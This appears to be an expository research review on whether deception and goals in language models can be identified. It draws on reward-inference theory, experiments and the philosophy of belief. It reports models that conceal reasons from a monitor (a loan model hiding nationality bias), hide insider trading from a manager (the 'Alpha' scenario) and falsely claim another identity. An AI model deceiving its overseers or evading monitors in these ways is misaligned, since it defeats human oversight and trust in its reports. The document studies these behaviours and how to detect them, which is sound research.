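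The difficulty comes from the way people infer mental states. Someone who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can usually guess the third. If a hungry dog scratches at a cupboard, it probably believes that there is food inside. People can infer this because they know the basic drives of animals, which are feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. No such list exists for language models. Smith and colleagues compare the obvious candidate, reducing the training loss, to the claim that an animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals do not think about. Observers of a language model therefore have to guess both the belief and the goal from the action alone. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are its statements, so observers have no other behaviour to compare them with.

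An animal can also mislead others without having any beliefs about them. A stick insect fools predators through its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be exploiting its owner's belief that it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely.

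Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a model trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or acquired a habit of criticising those applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow.

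A false statement can also be read as role-play. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model guards a secret facility after a security incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which counts as dishonest under MASK's rules. But it also described the guard's posture and steady voice, as a novel would, so it may have been writing fiction without intending to mislead anyone. When the researchers told Gemini to stop role-playing, it almost always dropped its MASK characters. But when a system prompt had told it that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. The prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false claims to be Qwen were sincere.

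Even people's beliefs can be partly indeterminate. Someone who says "I left my keycard at home" may believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the bedroom, and there may be no fact about which of these they believe. Smith and colleagues still expect strategic deception to be identifiable in AI systems in principle, as it is in intelligent animals, but they think current test cases are too ambiguous to show whether a detector works.

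### Planners and rewards

A mathematical result makes a similar point about inferring what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by two things. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. Biases, false beliefs and limited foresight all belong to the planner. A pair explains the agent's behaviour if

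p(R) = π

Take an agent that always chooses tea over coffee. Two opposite descriptions fit:

| Agent | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Takes the highest reward | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 1 | Takes the lowest reward | Tea |

This works for any agent. For every planner p there is an opposite planner −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Reversing both parts then cancels out:

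(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The two descriptions agree in every possible situation, so further observation cannot distinguish them. The choice between them still matters, because an assistant that accepted the wrong one would bring this agent coffee. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a strange enough planner. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a proof that, whatever policy an assistant follows, some possible reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible loss.

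#### Why simplicity does not choose

Simplicity gives no clear reason to prefer either description of the tea drinker. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Two minus signs turn one description into the other, so their lengths differ by at most a small constant.

Simplicity can even favour absurd descriptions. One such description pairs a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π with a reward of zero for everything. Describing this pair takes little more than describing π. Every other pair that fits also contains enough information to compute π, so none can be much shorter. A description of a real person that others would accept is probably much longer, because it has to specify the person's biases and how strong they are. It would have to include, for example, that seeing an irrelevant number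 beforehand affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

This last step is an argument rather than a proof, because nobody has formally defined an acceptable description. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages that can express operations such as negation briefly.

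People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Similarly, someone watching a dog can use knowledge of the animal's drives to interpret its behaviour. For a language model, two research groups with different assumptions could reach stable but opposite conclusions from the same behaviour.

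### Whether activations supply the missing constraint

The theorem assumes that the observer knows only the agent's behaviour, but interpretability researchers can also examine how a network produces that behaviour. Doing so can rule out many descriptions. Suppose the tea drinker is a program that stores 1 for tea and −1 for coffee and selects the drink with the larger number. If swapping the stored numbers makes it choose coffee, it is not a planner that ignores rewards.

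But the program's arithmetic does not show what the numbers mean. One observer may call them rewards and the agent rational, while another may call them the negatives of the rewards, so that the agent reliably picks what it likes least. Almost everyone would choose the first reading, because they assume that agents tend to pursue what they want. That assumption is reasonable, but it does not come from the program. Access to the internals therefore rules out some descriptions, and choosing among the rest still requires normative assumptions. Even full access does not always leave a single description, as the many valid explanations of tiny logic networks showed.

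A network may also have no separate component for the goal or intention that its behaviour suggests. Smith and colleagues describe a range of cases. In the easiest, a single feature is active whenever the model deceives. At the other extreme, the model is an enormous table of stored answers. Some of these answers would count as deceptive to an outside observer, but nothing about how they are stored would help a probe find other deceptive answers.

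A chess program is an intermediate case. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, but it has no component for them and finds each one by searching through possible moves. An opponent could predict its play from this pattern, but a probe trained on some of these moves might fail on others. Deception in language models could be similar, in which case "the model deceives" would be a stable description of the model's behavior but not of any internal feature. However, Smith and colleagues do not think the chess program's exact mechanism is very plausible in language models.

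### Four misattributions

A misleading answer may also have nothing to do with deception. If one coin flip decides whether a system says it will trade on insider information, and a second, independent flip decides whether it says it will admit this, then one time in four the system says that it will trade and will not admit it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses this example to introduce four mistakes in research on deception and tests for them in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

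*Deferred commitment* means treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. In the experiment, the prompt asked a model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain its own choice. When the model later had to reveal its choice, its answers were spread over the ten options and changed when the question was repeated. When the prompt had stated the secret choice, the model put about 99.9 percent of the answer probability on the right option, and its answers almost stopped changing.

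The same questions gave stable answers when there was a secret choice to report and unstable answers when there was not. This is the clearest example of instability that does not come from the tool. An unstable readout of an intention may therefore mean the model had not formed one.

*Selection misattribution* means treating an answer as the model's preference when random sampling produced it. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the sampling step can pick one that doesn't have the highest score. Shkolnikov asked yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. When the sampling rule allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false, and some were false even though the model had scored the true answer higher. An outside random selector with no information about the log gave the false answer about 53 percent of the time.

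*Utility misattribution* means assuming that a model prefers a falsehood because misleading someone brings an advantage. To test this, Shkolnikov rebuilt a well-known scenario in which a trading system called Alpha acts on a secret tip about a merger and then has to answer its manager's questions. In one version, the manager already knows about the tip. Her knowledge affected the models' preference for hiding it, which was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when she did not know, although hiding it brought no financial gain. The difference depended heavily on how the question was phrased, at 59 and 25 points for positively framed questions but only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones.

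*Emergence misattribution* means concluding that a deceptive strategy originated in the model when the prompt or the training data may have supplied it. Here the prompt gave Alpha either a motive for concealment or the same motive plus an explicit strategy of presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the strategy increased the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When the models could reason first and Shkolnikov cut the reasoning off just before it committed to an answer, the gaps were 36 and 29 points. A motive therefore had much less effect than a ready-made strategy, but this does not show that models cannot develop such a strategy themselves.

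#### Whose objective it serves

Even if researchers find a mechanism that causes deception, they may not know whose objective it serves. The objective could come from the prompt, the character the model is playing, patterns in the training data or the software that keeps calling the model until a task is finished. Shkolnikov argues that because these sources can explain the behaviour, the behaviour is not evidence that the model also has an objective of its own.

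One experiment tried to separate the character's objective from the model's. The prompt said that Alpha's gains were fictional and that the model would receive a separate score. Both objectives affected the answers, but the model's own score had the larger effect, about 6 points versus 1 in Gemma and 11 versus 3 in Qwen. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models did not reliably register Alpha's payoff and the two stakes were not comparable.

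An objective's origin is separate from its stability. Everything in a trained network comes from its training or its input, including features that nobody doubts, such as an edge detector. An objective learned from stories about villains could still be a definite internal state that recurs in every training run. Uncertainty about whose objective it is matters for responsibility and control, but does not by itself make an explanation of the mechanism unstable.

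### Quine, Dennett and the realists

Long before language models existed, philosophers disagreed about whether beliefs and goals have a single correct description, and their positions lead to different expectations about how stable explanations of them should be.

Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, starts from the premise that two physical theories, A and B, may contradict each other and yet agree with every possible observation. He then imagines a linguist translating the work of a physicist who speaks an unknown language. The linguist can match sentences about observable events by seeing when the physicist accepts them. But one translation of the remaining sentences may attribute theory A to the physicist and another theory B, with about equal ease. New experiments cannot decide between the translations, because both theories fit all the data. Asking the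 physicist does not help either, because the linguist can translate the answers in both ways.

Quine thinks brain research would not settle the matter, because some distinctions that people can express in words may have no physical difference behind them. He doubts that it even makes sense to ask which theory the physicist *really* believes. His argument applies only to the extent that observation leaves the choice of theory open, so someone who thinks this happens only in the most speculative physics has to accept indeterminacy only there.

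For neural networks, this view predicts that descriptions close to observable inputs will be stable, but that more theoretical ones, such as descriptions of intentions, may not be, even with full access to activations. The view applies only to descriptions that fit *all* possible evidence equally well. It therefore doesn't cover many rival descriptions of deception probes, because a further experiment could distinguish between them, as one experiment did for truth and obedience.

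In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) takes an intermediate position. He discusses pictures of 900 dots that show black and white bars partly hidden by random noise. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every dot. Beliefs and desires are real in this sense, he argues, because people can use them to predict behaviour without tracing every event in the brain. But two observers can find different patterns in the same data, because one may treat as noise what the other treats as part of the pattern.

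Dennett applies this to two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Suppose each predicts the same 100 decisions of hers. Both are right about 70 and wrong about 10, Brown alone is right about 10, and Jones alone is right about the other 10. Each is 80 percent accurate, and if their separate successes follow no pattern, neither can use them to improve. In Dennett's view, there may then be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs. Details of her brain just before a decision might show which prediction was about to come true, but he does not think this would refute the other interpretation, because the person who made it had accepted some errors in exchange for simplicity.

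Dennett reports that Donald Davidson thought such differences were harmless, like those between the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. On this view, in the terms used for dictionaries, a person's beliefs would be identifiable up to a change of scale. Dennett replies that Brown and Jones make different predictions, whereas switching between temperature scales never changes a prediction.

Realists reject this indeterminacy. Darmstadter argues in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief* that it has awkward consequences for ordinary ideas about belief, since one of two equally legitimate translations of a sentence could be true and the other false. Jerry Fodor, who took the strongest realist position that Dennett discusses, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in a person's behaviour is also present, more clearly, as structures in the brain, like sentences in an inner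 language. He thought everyday psychology gives a blurred view of these structures because errors and other disturbances also affect behaviour.

Applied to goals, this view offers a test. A goal is a definite internal state if the system contains a representation of the outcome and that representation guides what it does. The chess program's fondness for discovered attacks would fail, and so would a language model's supposed goal of reducing its training loss, unless the model represented that loss. The positions lead to these expectations:

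| Position | What should happen as tools and data improve |
|---|---|
| Fodor's realism | Rival descriptions give way to one, which matches an internal structure |
| Davidson's realism | Descriptions still differ in form, but one can convert each into the others |
| Dennett's patterns | Several descriptions may keep predicting well and disagreeing about some cases |
| Quine's indeterminacy | Descriptions of observable behaviour converge, but more theoretical ones need not |

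### Evidence for definite goals

Consistent preferences would be one kind of evidence for realism. If a model ranked outcomes the same way however someone phrased the choice, it would be natural to say that it had definite goals. But this would not establish Fodor's view, because Dennett also expects consistent patterns and, by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the reverse of any consistent ranking fits the behaviour equally well if one also reverses the planner.

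A more demanding test is whether behaviour changes in the right direction when a different action serves the goal. Shkolnikov told Alpha that its objective was to maximise quarterly returns and varied whether concealment preserved the trade's gains or lost them. A system that pursued this objective should conceal more in the first case and less in the second. For positively framed questions, the objective increased concealment by 12 points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen when concealment preserved the gains, but also by 3 and 4 points when it lost them.

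The direction of the effect counts against a definite goal of maximising returns, and the models may instead have associated such an objective with secretive traders. But the increase was smaller when concealment was costly, as expected if the goal had some influence. The models also failed some checks of whether they had registered the payoff correctly, so they may have pursued the goal with a mistaken belief about how to reach it. Either a different goal or a false belief can explain the result, which is again the problem of joint attribution.

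Evidence about internal states is more favourable to the realist. The model that denied its belief about the user's gender still used it when translating, so the belief affected more than one kind of behaviour. Smith and colleagues consider tests of this kind promising, though they warn that such a model may still be playing a role. The small region of activation space behind emergent misalignment is also a definite internal structure that affects behaviour on many subjects, as Fodor's view requires. But it distinguishes reckless speakers from careful ones, and recklessness is a character trait that does not specify an outcome the model is trying to bring about. Researchers would have better evidence that they had located a goal if they replaced the representation of one outcome with that of another and the model then pursued the new outcome, by suitable means, in tasks they had not used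 to find the representation. The evidence would be stronger still if the same representation recurred in models trained from different seeds.

A deception detector might be useful before anyone settles these questions. Smith and colleagues suggest testing one in games where players gain by lying. A player with a useful detector should win more than half of their games against an equally skilled player without one. This test doesn't require anyone to decide which statements were deceptive. The games would have to vary, because in a game such as Werewolf, a detector could succeed only by recognising who has the secret role that requires lying.
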